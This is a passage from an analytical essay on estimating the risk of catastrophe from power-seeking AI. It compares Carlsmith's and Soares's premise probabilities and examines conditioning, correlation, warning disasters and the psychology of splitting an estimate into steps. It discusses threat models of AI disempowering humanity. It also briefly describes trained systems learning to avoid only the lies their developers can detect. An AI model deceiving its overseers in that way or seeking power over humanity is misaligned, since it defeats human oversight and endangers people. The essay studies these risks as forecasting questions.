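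Soares's last four numbers multiply to 81% and Carlsmith's to 9.9%. The new weights raise the estimator's chance of catastrophe from 24% to 31%, so forgetting to update them would make her estimate about seven percentage points too low. That is a substantial error, but even the corrected estimate is far below Soares's 81%.

The correction is modest because the two men's estimates for the early premises aren't very far apart. Plenty of people who weren't worried about catastrophe also expected very capable AI. Carlsmith notes that in April 2021 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first artificial general intelligence would be publicly known by 2038. When a premise that nearly everybody expected comes true, it is little evidence that one side is right. An estimator would learn far more about whom to trust if the third premise came true, since Soares gave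 it 90% and Carlsmith 40%.

Soares's argument is strongest when the person who wrote the list was predicting that every item on it would happen. Carlsmith wrote his premises as the requirements of an argument he had doubts about, so their coming true would be weaker evidence that anyone had foresight.

### A theorem about trusting a source

A result about logical inductors seems to support a much stronger conclusion. A logical inductor is an idealized reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Suppose a fast program prints an endless series of statements that are consistent with one another and with the reasoner's axioms. The probability that the reasoner gives each statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, tends to 1 as the series goes on, even if no statement follows logically from the others. In effect, the reasoner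 comes to trust the program without knowing how it works, as the investor does with the market.

The theorem is about a limit, so it implies nothing about any particular early term. The reasoner might need six statements or six billion before it trusts the program. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a sensible person who has accepted several true premises about AI from one source should be nearly certain of the next.

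Suppose two programs print the same first five statements, and then one prints a claim while the other prints its denial. The theorem applies to both programs as long as each series is consistent. But the claim and its denial can't both be nearly certain, so the theorem can't be used to predict the sixth statement. A list of premises about AI has the same problem, because "everything goes wrong" and "everything goes wrong until people finally react" are both simple patterns that may agree for the first five premises. The theorem does show that an ideal reasoner can rationally defer to a source it doesn't understand. How quickly a person should do so, over six premises in ordinary language, depends on the kind of evidence that Soares and Carlsmith were arguing about.

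### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky accused of multiplying badly conditioned numbers, published his working in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011). He was deciding whether to pay about $300 a year to be frozen at death. He would have paid at most $10,000 a year for guaranteed revival, so he needed a chance of at least 1 in 33. He listed the ways the plan could fail, starting with botched paperwork and ending with problems with the technology for reviving people, and gave each a probability assuming that nothing earlier on the list had gone wrong.

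One of the failures Kaufman listed was that his cryonics company would go out of business. This is much more likely if society collapses, but that came earlier on the list, so his estimate for the company covered only the futures in which society survives. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Kaufman gave another example. He thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got as far as attempting it would very probably have cheap and powerful computers. The charge that he used unconditional probabilities is therefore wrong, and he wondered whether Yudkowsky had overlooked the explanation because it was in a footnote.

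He conceded much more on whether people update far enough. He agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen three surprising things happen and fully absorbed them. He had tried his best, but called the difficulty a real drawback of such models and a reason to take their predictions less seriously. He also admitted that the first version of the list had so many catch-all "other" items that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure; he corrected this in a later version.

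Other people then filled in the later version. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* compares their answers with Kaufman's, and the estimated chances of success range from 1 in 2 to his own 1 in 1,500. A long list of conditional failures therefore doesn't lead everyone to a tiny number. He differed most from the others on the chance that current methods of freezing don't preserve everything that matters in the brain. He put it at 95%, and nobody else in the comparison went above 60%. If he had used 33%, as one of them did, his answer would have been about 1 in 110. This disagreement is about brains and freezing rather than about how far to update on earlier successes.

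Listing the items separately also let readers correct them. Kaufman had initially put the chance that the company would accidentally let him thaw at 40%. After a reader pointed out that frozen bodies stay cold for a while without perfect refrigeration, he lowered it to 5%, and that change alone raised his estimated chance of success by more than half.

### Where conditioning works

Kaufman's best evidence for the method comes from conversion funnels, the steps by which, for example, visitors to a business's website become customers. A company estimates the share of people who get through each step and multiplies the shares. He says these estimates do pretty well, and a lot better than guessing the overall rate directly, but he gives no figures.

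A company can count the conditional probabilities in its sales funnel. If 100 of 1,000 visitors open an account and 30 of those 100 buy something, the probability that someone who opens an account will buy is 30%. People who open accounts are keener than the average visitor, and the figure reflects this without anyone having to imagine what such people are like. Funnels are therefore good evidence that multiplying measured conditional probabilities works. Yudkowsky can accept this, because his complaint is about conditional probabilities that people have to imagine. AI forecasts rely on these, since there are no past cases for counting how often a trillion-dollar AI disaster leads to the disempowerment of humanity.

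Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the mathematics in a reply to *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue on the website LessWrong. In the dialogue, one character thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, because about two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful to correct, and people won't get all of them right on the first attempt. The other asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy used against optimists. Twenty-four steps at 95% each give a 29% chance of success. If the true chance of success were 90%, the average step would need about 99.6%, and most people would hesitate to give an estimate that high.

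Byrnes joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. But he agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that people often count optional stages as required and condition too little on the earlier ones. Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this and still advise against using the method.

Byrnes also gave an example that complicates the usual advice to raise later estimates. Suppose a team of AI developers fixes three problems in a row, each only after it occurs. Byrnes thinks these successes should make an observer less confident that the team will prevent a fourth problem before it happens. A team that had prevented all three would deserve more confidence. The premise "the team handled three problems" would be true of both teams. The wording of a premise often leaves out how it came true, which can matter as much as whether it did.

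### Setting the first two premises to 1

Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, but his first two premises can come true long before then. An estimator who thinks both are already true no longer has to imagine them and can set each to 1. Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for the other four premises gives 40% × 65% × 40% × 95%, or about 9.9%.

Whether the premises hold depends partly on how strictly one reads them. For the first, Carlsmith requires an APS system to automate its tasks almost fully, though many smaller systems working together would count. The system must also be able to judge, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and use that understanding in its plans. Someone can be very impressed by AI agents and still think they need too much human help to meet this standard. Others may think that these agents, taken together, already meet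 it.

The second premise has had stronger support. Greenblatt put it near 95% at the end of the 2025 exchange about it. The remaining doubt makes little difference to the total. An estimator who is 90% sure that both premises hold gets 8.9%.

On Carlsmith's numbers, a rise of this size was more likely than not. There was a 52% chance that both premises would come true, raising his estimate from 5.1% to 9.9%, and a 48% chance that one would fail, lowering it to close to zero, so the average is still 5.1%. He gives the general limit in *Predictable updating about AI risk*: you should never think it more than 50% likely that your probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. If you did, your expected future probability would be higher than your present one, and you should have raised it already. A 52% chance of slightly less than doubling is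 just within the limit. So growing more worried as the early premises come true is not a sign that the original estimate was wrong.

A rise well above 9.9% needs another explanation. Either the later numbers were too low from the start, or there is new evidence beyond the truth of the first two premises. Carlsmith's estimate had already gone above 10% by May 2022. Certainty about the first two premises would have raised it only to 9.9%, so unless he had become nearly certain of both, he must also have raised his probability for a later premise or his small allowance for excluded routes.

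The probability of a later premise can depend on when the earlier ones come true. Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise has to cover every date up to 2070 at which APS systems might become feasible. He wrote that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect", referring to building fully aligned systems, but researchers will have had only a few of those years if APS systems arrive soon after he wrote. An early arrival also leaves more time before 2070 for a deployed system to do damage. Timing mattered even more in Soares's estimate, where most of the chance of survival came from the possibility of having more time than he expected. He said that he would give much better odds if advanced AI came after 2070.

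The way the earlier premises come true could raise or lower the estimate for the third. Another commenter on *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* argued that language models get most of their abilities from imitating human choices, and so get a good deal of alignment "for free", because they won't grab power in situations where humans wouldn't. If APS systems came about this way, the estimate for the third premise should probably fall, although the argument weakens as developers rely on other kinds of training. Carlsmith also allowed that planning and an understanding of power might emerge as unwanted by-products of making systems more sophisticated. That would suggest designers have limited control over what they build, and the estimate should rise.

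The table gives the chance of catastrophe with the first two premises set to 1 and the fourth and sixth kept at 65% and 95%. It uses several values for the third premise and two for the fifth, which Carlsmith had thought of revising. Apart from his original 40% for each, the values for the third and fifth are only illustrations.

| Third premise | Total if the fifth is 40% | Total if the fifth is 55% |
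|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| 40% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| 60% | 14.8% | 20.4% |

The early date seems a good reason to go somewhat above 40% on the third premise, unless there is equally good evidence that alignment has turned out easier than Carlsmith feared. But a higher number today wouldn't prove that he updated too little in 2021, because his 40% was an average over early and late arrivals. To distinguish an old mistake from a response to news, an estimator would have to write down in advance a number for each of the main ways a premise might come true, then compare the relevant number with what she believes when one of them happens. Carlsmith gave one number for each premise, so nobody can work out how much of his later rise corrected a mistake.

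## Working out how correlation changes the product

An estimator who finds conditional probabilities hard to imagine may want to multiply unconditional ones and then adjust the product for correlation. She would need to know how strong the correlation is, because the same unconditional probabilities are consistent with very different probabilities that all the premises are true.

### The range that unconditional probabilities allow

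Picture 100 possible futures again, with one premise true in 70 of them and another in 60. Both are true in at most 60 futures, which happens if the second premise is never true without the first. Both are true in at least 30, because the first is false in 30 futures and the second in 40, and even if those failures never coincide they account for only 70. Independence would give 42. The same reasoning works for any number of premises:

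max(0, P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) − (n − 1)) ≤ P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) ≤ the smallest of P(A₁), …, P(Aₙ).

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is 100% minus the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false. If those chances add up to more than 100%, at least one premise could be false in every possible future, so the lower bound is zero. For the commuter whose bus has a 20% chance of being late and whose train has a 15% chance, the chance that both are late must be between 0 and 15%. The actual chance is 12%, close to the upper bound, because snow delays both.

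If we read Carlsmith's six numbers as unconditional, the probability that all six premises are true can't exceed the smallest number, 40%. It could be as low as 0, because the chances of failure (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) add up to 215%, which is more than 100%. Multiplying the six numbers gives 5.1%, which would be correct if the premises were independent, but the numbers don't show that they are.

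The meaning of the premises narrows this range considerably. The fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, which could hardly happen unless the first four were true. If its unconditional probability were 40%, the first five premises would all be true in nearly 40 futures out of 100. The sixth premise, that such a disempowerment would be a catastrophe, would be false in at most 5 of those 100. The probability of catastrophe would therefore be roughly 35% to 40%, and multiplying the six numbers would underestimate it by a factor of seven or more.

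The philosopher David Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises as unconditional claims in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and mentions the change in a footnote. This is harmless when discussing whether the premises are true, but attaching Carlsmith's percentages to the unconditional versions and multiplying them would be a mistake.

Correlation would matter much less with Soares's numbers for the same premises, which were all 85% or higher. The premises' chances of failure add up to 35%. Even if his numbers were unconditional, the probability that all the premises hold would have to be between 65% and 85%, and multiplying the numbers gives 69%. There is far more room for error when several premises have middling probabilities, as Carlsmith's do.

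### A jar of beans

A jar holds beans that are all red, all blue or all green, and each colour is equally likely. If somebody draws six beans, the chance that all six are blue is one in three. The chain rule gives this as 1/3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, because once the first bean is blue, the others must be too. Each bean considered alone also has a one-in-three chance of being blue, so multiplying the six chances as if the draws were independent would give 1 in 729, or about 0.14%.

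That is the upper bound. The same jar also illustrates the lower one, because "the first bean is blue" and "the second bean is red" each have a probability of one in three but are never both true. If the jar instead held a huge, well-stirred, equal mixture of the three colours, the chance of drawing six blue beans in a row would be about 1 in 729. Someone who knew only that each bean had a one-in-three chance of being blue couldn't tell which kind of jar it was.

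### A common cause, worked through

Most lists of premises fall somewhere between the two jar examples. Suppose a hidden factor has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each of six premises has an 80% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. The premises are otherwise independent. An estimator who can't see the factor should give each premise, considered alone, a 50% chance.

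Six premises at 50% multiply to 1.6%. The right answer comes from calculating the two cases separately and giving each a weight of one half:

½ × 0.8⁶ + ½ × 0.2⁶ = 13.1%.

This is more than eight times as high, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the factor holds.

The chain rule gives the same 13.1%. Each premise that comes true is evidence that the factor holds, which makes the next premise more likely. If the first premise comes true, the chance that the factor holds rises from 50% to 80%, so the second premise has a probability of 80% × 80% + 20% × 20%, or 68%. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

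| Premise | Chance that the factor holds, given all earlier premises | Probability of the premise, given all earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 34% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% | 26% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 80% | 13.1% |

The conditional probabilities rise quickly and then level off, because after three true premises the estimator is already almost sure that the factor holds.

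Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that worlds in which the first surprising stages come true probably contain some underlying force that connects all the stages. He thinks the later conditional probabilities should then be so high that splitting the claim into more stages couldn't lower the total. The example has such a force, but it raises the later probabilities only to 80%, so the product keeps falling with each added premise and would be 5.4% with ten.

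The more the factor affects each premise, the higher the conditional probabilities go. If each premise were 95% likely with the factor and 5% likely without it, the later probabilities would approach 95% and the six premises would multiply to 36.8%. With 60% and 40%, the product would be 2.5%. In both cases, each premise considered alone is 50% likely. Soares therefore needs to show both that Carlsmith's premises have a common cause and that this cause makes each of them nearly certain.

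An estimator can also miss part of the correlation by conditioning each premise on only the one before it. Gregory Lewis, a forecaster who commented on Carlsmith's post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), recommended paying attention to "P(B|A), P(C|B) etc.", though he was writing informally and may have meant conditioning on all the earlier premises. Conditioning on only the previous premise works if each stage affects later ones only through the next, as when a quarrel between two countries makes war more likely only by leading them to mobilize. It fails when a hidden factor links the premises, because one true premise is weaker evidence for the factor than five are. In the example, this shortcut would give 68% for every premise after the first, and a product of 7.3%.

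### Correcting twice

The correct conditional probabilities already include the correlation, so an estimator who uses them shouldn't raise the product again. In the example, multiplying the correct 50%, 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80% gives an answer 8.4 times the one that assumes independence. If the estimator then multiplied that answer by 8.4 to account for correlation, she would get an impossible probability of 110%.

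Usually the mistake is harder to see. A reader might accept each of an author's conditional probabilities and then double the product because the premises are "obviously correlated". The doubled figure looks reasonable, but it is inconsistent with the probabilities the reader has just accepted.

A correction is justified if the estimator conditioned too little, and its size depends on how far she fell short. If the estimator in the example moves each number only halfway from 50% to its correct value, she gets 5.1% (which matches Carlsmith's total only by coincidence) and needs to multiply it by about 2.6. Working out that factor requires knowing how much of the correlation she had already included, not just that the premises are correlated.

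Anyone who thinks Carlsmith's 5.1% neglects correlation should therefore say which of his conditional probabilities is too low and why, as Soares did for the fifth premise.

### Correlation in the world and in belief

Premises can be correlated in the world, as bus and train delays are when snow causes both, whether or not anybody knows about the snow. Premises can also be correlated only in the beliefs of the person estimating them. Suppose a stranger says that a bridge in Norway and a museum in Peru have both closed. Neither closure affects the other, but someone who checks and finds the bridge closed has reason to trust the stranger more about the museum.

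The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of correlation, whether the hidden factor in the example is the weather or the stranger's reliability. The difference matters to people who want to change the outcome, because clearing the snow would help both the bus and the train, but discrediting the stranger would not reopen the bridge or the museum.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith lists factors of both kinds that might connect his premises, including a fast or concentrated take-off, general incompetence, and Yudkowsky being right about things in general.

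A take-off is the rise of the leading AI systems from abilities somewhat beyond today's to much greater and more dangerous ones. A fast take-off could make several premises more likely together, which would be a correlation between events in the world. Carlsmith argues that it would leave less time to learn from alignment failures and put safeguards in place, and that a lead of a few months would give a developer or an AI system a larger advantage over its rivals.

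Incompetence is a less reliable common cause because it can also reduce the risk. Soares expected the last stage of AI development to resemble *Catch-22*, a novel in which everyone bungles the war. Carlsmith replied that some of what people call incompetence would help, such as distrusting strange new technology, reacting very strongly to small accidents and regulating heavily, as with nuclear power. A society that might blunder into using a dangerous system might also ban the whole line of research after a minor failure.

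Uncertainty about whether Yudkowsky is right makes the premises correlated in an estimator's beliefs. Soares shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, so his numbers can represent that view here. In this example, the estimator starts with invented weights of 80% on Carlsmith's numbers and 20% on Soares's. In the table's middle column, she keeps these weights throughout. In the last column, she revises them each time she assumes that a premise is true.

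| Premise | Average with fixed weights | Correct probability, given all earlier premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 69% | 69% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 84% | 85% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 50% | 55% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 71% | 79% |
| 5. Humanity is disempowered | 51% | 72% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 96% | 99% |
| Product | 10% | 18% |

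The largest difference is in the fifth premise. By then, four predictions that Soares made more confidently than Carlsmith have come true, which raises the weight on Soares's numbers from 20% to 57%. The estimator doesn't need to believe that any additional cause connects the premises. She can also avoid the revisions by calculating each man's total before she averages, which again gives about 18% (80% × 5.1% + 20% × 69%).

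Doubt about a whole way of thinking also correlates the premises in an estimator's beliefs, and the estimator can easily discount for it too many times. Carlsmith had a background sense that visions of the future like the one in his report generally turn out to be wrong. In his replies to Soares, he added that the usual picture of AI systems as roughly rational agents might be misguided. If it is, several premises may fail together.

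Suppose there is a 20% chance that the picture is misguided, in which case all four premises are false. Otherwise, each premise has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance that all four are true is then 80% × 0.8⁴, or 33%. An estimator who applies the same 20% doubt to every premise gives each of them 64% and gets 17%. Her mistake is to keep doubting the picture after assuming that the first premise is true, which in this example means that the picture isn't misguided. Soares similarly says that "model uncertainty" should be much lower in the later stages. Carlsmith says that he "hazily" included such doubts in his probabilities, but he doesn't explain how he divided them among the premises, so readers can't check whether he counted them too often.

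A similar problem affects Carlsmith's sensitivity tests. When he set all the premises to low values, and then all to high values, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. (The preprint gives the lower figure as 1%, but Carlsmith twice wrote 0.1% in comments on the draft.) Drawing each premise's value at random from its range gave a narrower spread, but he notes that this method misses some correlations. If he is too optimistic about AI in general, several of his numbers are probably too low, and independent draws will seldom put all of them near the same end of their ranges.

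### Independent causes, correlated premises

Carlsmith may be right that the difficulty of alignment, the arrival date of advanced AI and the quality of civilization's response are nearly unrelated. His premises could still be correlated in the world, because some of them depend on more than one of these factors.

Two dice rolls, for example, are independent of each other, but "the first die shows a six" and "the total is at least ten" are not. Each has a probability of one in six, and the probability that both are true is one in twelve, three times what multiplying would give. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones. Like the total, it depends on two things, how hard alignment is in itself and how much researchers have learned by the time APS systems arrive. The arrival date therefore affects both this premise and the first one,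 even if it doesn't affect how hard alignment is in itself.

This also matters to Carlsmith's explanation of why he is more hopeful than Soares. He said that he gave more weight to favourable possibilities for many variables, including easy alignment, slower take-off, a competent society and the ability to correct mistakes, and that "this adds up". But the probabilities of these possibilities can simply be added only if no two of them occur in the same future. If alignment is easy mostly in futures where take-off is also slow, the two reasons for hope largely overlap, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than if the two were independent.

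### Disasters that serve as warnings

Correlation can also lower the product. If two premises are each 50% likely, but the second falls to 30% when the first is true, the chance of both is 15% rather than 25%. The chain rule gives the correct result here too, as long as the estimator uses 30% for the second premise.

For AI, the most discussed possibility of this kind is that a trillion-dollar disaster will frighten people into preventing anything worse. Carlsmith thinks serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps worldwide bans that would seem impossible in calmer times. Nuclear accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. He also mentions human cloning as something people have held back from mainly for ethical reasons.

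The fourth and fifth premises are still positively correlated overall, because disempowering humanity would do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's conditional estimate of 40% for the fifth premise would be higher if people didn't respond to disasters, but it is above that premise's unconditional probability of 5.4%.

To find the negative correlation, an estimator can divide trillion-dollar disasters into two groups. Some are warnings, after which people regain control and have time to respond. In the others, the damage is the first stage of a takeover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the disasters are warnings, and that AI systems eventually disempower humanity after 10% of the warnings and in 85% of the other cases. The fifth premise then has a probability of 60% × 10% + 40% × 85% = 40%, which matches Carlsmith's estimate.

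Soares would change both the share of warnings and the chance that people respond well to one. He expects few warnings because he thinks only a narrow range of ability would produce one, since a small improvement in the quality of a system's thinking could greatly increase what it can do. He offers an analogy that he admits is poor: a million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds might be useful for a task where the same hours from six-year-olds would be useless. AI developers might take a system from one level to the other in a weekend.

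Carlsmith was not convinced that abilities generally jump like this. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time before any could cross the Atlantic. He found it plausible that a system almost able to build advanced nanotechnology could already do some impressive things. Soares agreed, but thought that getting 90% of the way to a world-changing technology wouldn't change the world 90% as much. Carlsmith was more convinced by another of Soares's comparisons, between the work of children and that of trained software engineers.

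The wording of the fourth premise makes the range wider than Soares's argument suggests. It counts the damage that misaligned systems do collectively, so a thousand separate failures costing a billion dollars each would meet its trillion-dollar threshold. People have also survived disasters that cost far more than that. Carlsmith cites estimates of about $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States alone, and about $770 billion for Chernobyl. But a thousand scattered failures might frighten people less than one spectacular disaster, so the additional warnings this wording includes may be weaker.

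Soares also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus. Carlsmith's report is fairly pessimistic about this too. A hurried fix may hide a problem without solving it. If developers penalize a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will catch, so visible failures could become rarer without the systems becoming any safer. And some developers may go ahead anyway, for profit or to keep up with their rivals. Carlsmith compares the situation to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

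The next table shows the probability of the fifth premise under different assumptions about warnings. The chance of disempowerment in the other disasters stays at 85%. The totals in brackets use Carlsmith's numbers for the remaining premises.

| Chance of disempowerment after a warning | 60% of disasters are warnings | 10% of disasters are warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% (total 5.1%) | 78% (total 10.0%) |
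| 60% | 70% (total 9.0%) | 83% (total 10.6%) |

How well people respond to warnings matters a lot if warnings are common but hardly at all if they are rare, in which case neither the coronavirus nor Chernobyl helps much in estimating the risk. Soares could be wrong about how people respond to warnings and still be right that the fifth premise should have a much higher probability.

Carlsmith mentioned revising his probability for the fifth premise in his reply to the argument that warnings would be rare, but he didn't give a new figure. Even if he raised it to 100%, his total would be only 12.8%, because on his numbers the first four premises have a 13.5% chance of all being true.

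Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, would lower the number instead. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports estimates that the forecasting organization Good Judgment collected from a group of them. Their median for the fifth premise was 5% in May 2023. The two-group calculation gives a number that low only if nearly all trillion-dollar disasters are warnings and humanity almost always keeps control afterwards. The superforecasters' figure isn't conclusive because, as Carlsmith notes, they have less of a track record on long-term questions.

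With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the superforecasters' 5% for the fifth premise gives a total of 0.6%, and Soares's 95% gives 12.2%. Both percentages are conditional on the first four premises, so the forecasters disagree about how strong the correlation is. Someone who raises the product simply because "the premises are correlated" has sided with Soares without deciding how often a trillion-dollar disaster would be a warning, or what people would do after one.

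## Checking whether splitting lowered the answer

An estimator who has chosen every conditional probability carefully may still suspect that the total came out too low because there were so many of them. In theory, the number of premises doesn't affect the total. Suppose a premise has a probability of 60%, and she splits it into two claims that are together equivalent to it. If the first is 75% likely, the second must be 80% likely given the first, because 75% × 80% = 60%.

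A reluctance to write very high numbers can lower the overall probability, as in the LessWrong dialogue about 24 steps. The table splits a claim that is really 90% likely into different numbers of equally likely parts. The last column gives the overall probability for someone who never puts any part above 95%.

| Number of parts | Probability each part needs | Total with a ceiling of 95% |
|---|---|---|
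| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 94.9% | 90% |
| 3 | 96.5% | 86% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 74% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 54% |
| 24 | 99.6% | 29% |

The whole claim has only a 10% chance of being false. Divided among 24 parts, that is about 0.4 percentage points each, so someone who reserves 5% for doubt at every part assigns far more doubt in total than the claim warrants. With two parts, a 95% ceiling does no harm. So splitting lowers the answer only if something keeps the estimator from giving the parts high enough probabilities, and the answer then falls further as the number of parts grows.

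### Soares's argument about middling numbers

Soares thinks splitting lowers the answer much more than a 95% ceiling would. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who try to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will drift towards 50% on each, and so towards a total of about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six premises at 50% give 1 in 64, or roughly 1.5%, and three give 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two totals (the square root of their product), which is 4.4%. Soares worried that the numbers in Carlsmith's report were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

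He also tried the experiment on himself. He got 77% from Carlsmith's shorter list and guessed that the longer one would give a lower figure, and it gave 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the problem either.

The splitting effect, on a small scale, accounts for about half of the eight-point drop. The last premise of the shorter list, that deployed systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale, covers the same claims as the last three premises of the longer one. Soares gave the single premise 95%. He gave the three parts 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 90%. If he had given each of the first two 97.5%, the total would have stayed at 95%, but he was rounding to the nearest 5%.

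The other half comes from the alignment premise, which nobody had split. Soares gave it 95% in the short list and 90% in the long one. The long list's figure assumes strong incentives, but he was already certain of those, so the assumption should not have changed his number. On his own view the two premises were the same claim, and the difference is unsurprising because he made the figures up on the spot.

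### Whether Carlsmith's 5% is a sign of bias

Setting every premise to 50% would give a total of about 1.5% for Carlsmith's six-premise list and 12.5% for his three-premise list. His actual totals were 5.1% and 4.6%. If a pull towards 50% had determined his answers, the shorter list would have given a total about eight times as high as the longer one, but it gave a slightly lower one. The fact that 5% lies between 1.5% and 12.5% is weak evidence of anything, because those two figures belong to different lists.

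Carlsmith used lower probabilities in his shorter list of premises, which kept the total steady. Their geometric mean is 36%, compared with 61% in the longer list. He gave 20% to the claim that Soares rated at 95%, while the three corresponding premises in his longer list multiply to 24.7%. In his case, merging premises slightly lowered the estimate, whereas the charge implies that merging should raise it.

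Carlsmith's result with the short list doesn't rule out this bias, because he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. If the long list had biased his 5% estimate, his answer from the short list would have had the same bias. A convincing test would randomly assign people to the long or short list and compare their totals. The superforecasters estimated the total directly as well as by multiplying, which comes closer to such a test than anything Carlsmith could do alone.

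Soares's argument also has a gap, because a pull towards 50% lowers the total only if the correct probabilities are above 50%. Suppose three premises are each 10% likely, so the correct total is 0.1%. An estimator who moves each number halfway to 50% will use 30% three times and get 2.7%, which is 27 times too high. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters' 5% for the fifth premise could complain that Carlsmith's 40% was pulled towards 50% in the same way. Soares's complaint that Carlsmith's probabilities are too low therefore depends on his reasons for thinking the premises are likely, and the formula adds little to those reasons.

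The formula also doesn't identify a number of premises that would make the estimate unbiased. With one premise, 1 in 2ⁿ is 50%, and an unsure person who guesses the chance of catastrophe directly may also be drawn toward 50%. If the true risk is small, that is a much worse answer than the 12.5% from three premises or the roughly 1.5% from six.

Soares accepted that three premises are better than six. Carlsmith replied that three is "pretty minimal". He said even the intuitive argument has at least two stages, since AI has to arrive and then kill everyone. He thought it natural to count three: advanced AI will arrive by 2070, alignment is a real and non-trivial problem, and people will fail to solve it and die. He said the argument basically requires all three.

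This is a good answer to the charge that Carlsmith padded the list, since it is hard to see which of the three premises he could drop without changing what the argument is about. But padding was only part of the complaint, because someone could use as few premises as possible and still give each one too low a probability. Checking for that means assessing his arguments for 65%, 35% and 20%, not the length of the list.

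### Psychological evidence for and against splitting

Research on how people judge probabilities gives some support to both sides. The conjunction fallacy is the best-known result in favour of splitting. People who read a description of a woman called Linda tend to rate "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who multiplies can't make this mistake, because a product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors.

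In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel studied a related error by having people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a compound event, made up of a series of single events. The choices suggested that people judge a compound event to be about as likely as its components. They therefore overestimate the probability of conjunctive events, in which every component has to happen, and underestimate that of disjunctive events, in which one component is enough.

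For example, a bet that pays only if seven independent events all happen, each with a 90% chance, wins 48% of the time. That is slightly worse than a coin toss, but someone whose estimate stays close to 90% will prefer it. Conversely, a bet that pays if at least one of seven independent 10% events happens wins 52% of the time, and the same person will choose the coin toss instead.

Applied to Carlsmith's list, this would mean that people who glance at all six premises and guess their combined probability will guess too high, since the typical premise is around 60% likely and the product is 5%. Multiplying corrects the error. Gregory Lewis, the forecaster who advised attending to each conditional step, gave a similar reason why splitting helps in geopolitics. He thinks people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen, and raise it too far after a suggestive first event, such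 as a clash that might lead to war. Considering the later steps usually lowers the forecast. But the longest chain he recalled using had four steps, so his experience doesn't cover chains of six or ten.

Two things limit how much Bar-Hillel's result supports Carlsmith. First, her subjects made mistakes in combining events, which multiplication corrects, but the dispute about AI is mostly over the probabilities being multiplied, which it can't correct. Second, if a catastrophe could come about in many separate ways, as Soares believes, her result also implies that people who guess its probability directly will guess too low.

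The main evidence against splitting is that when people estimate parts separately, the sum tends to exceed estimates of the whole. In one experiment, people estimated the share of deaths in the United States due to cancer (18%), heart attack (22%) and all other natural causes (33%), for a total of 73%. Other people estimated the share due to all natural causes together at 58%. Psychologists call this the subadditivity effect, and Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that it appears consistently. One plausible reason is that naming a cause reminds people of cases they had overlooked.

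Each premise that could be false is a way for the catastrophe not to happen. Going through the premises prompts an estimator to think of reasons each might be false, and any probability she gives those reasons lowers her estimate of catastrophe. Suppose that, asked directly, she would put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 75%. If going through the ways one by one inflated that figure in the same ratio as in the experiment, 73 to 58, it would become 94%, and her estimate of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 6%. There is no evidence that the ratio carries over from causes of death to premises about AI, but the example shows that when catastrophe is the less likely outcome, modestly overestimating the chance of avoiding it can remove most of the estimated risk. The same inflation may have affected Kaufman's first cryonics list, which had many catch-all "other" items.

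Another explanation of the effect is that people's estimates are noisy. If a part has a 0.4% chance of failing, an estimate can be at most 0.4 percentage points too low, but it can be much too high. Imprecision about very small numbers could therefore explain the reluctance to write 99.6%, without any special motive such as a wish to seem modest.

But an inconsistency between the whole and the parts doesn't show which is wrong. Roughly nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so in the experiment the estimates for the parts together came closer to the truth than the estimate for the whole. An estimator whose premises imply a lower risk than her direct guess may likewise have thought of real obstacles while working through the premises that she overlooked when guessing. Neither line of research measures how large these errors are when people estimate the risk from AI, which is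 a good reason to make the estimate both ways.

### A chain of ten steps

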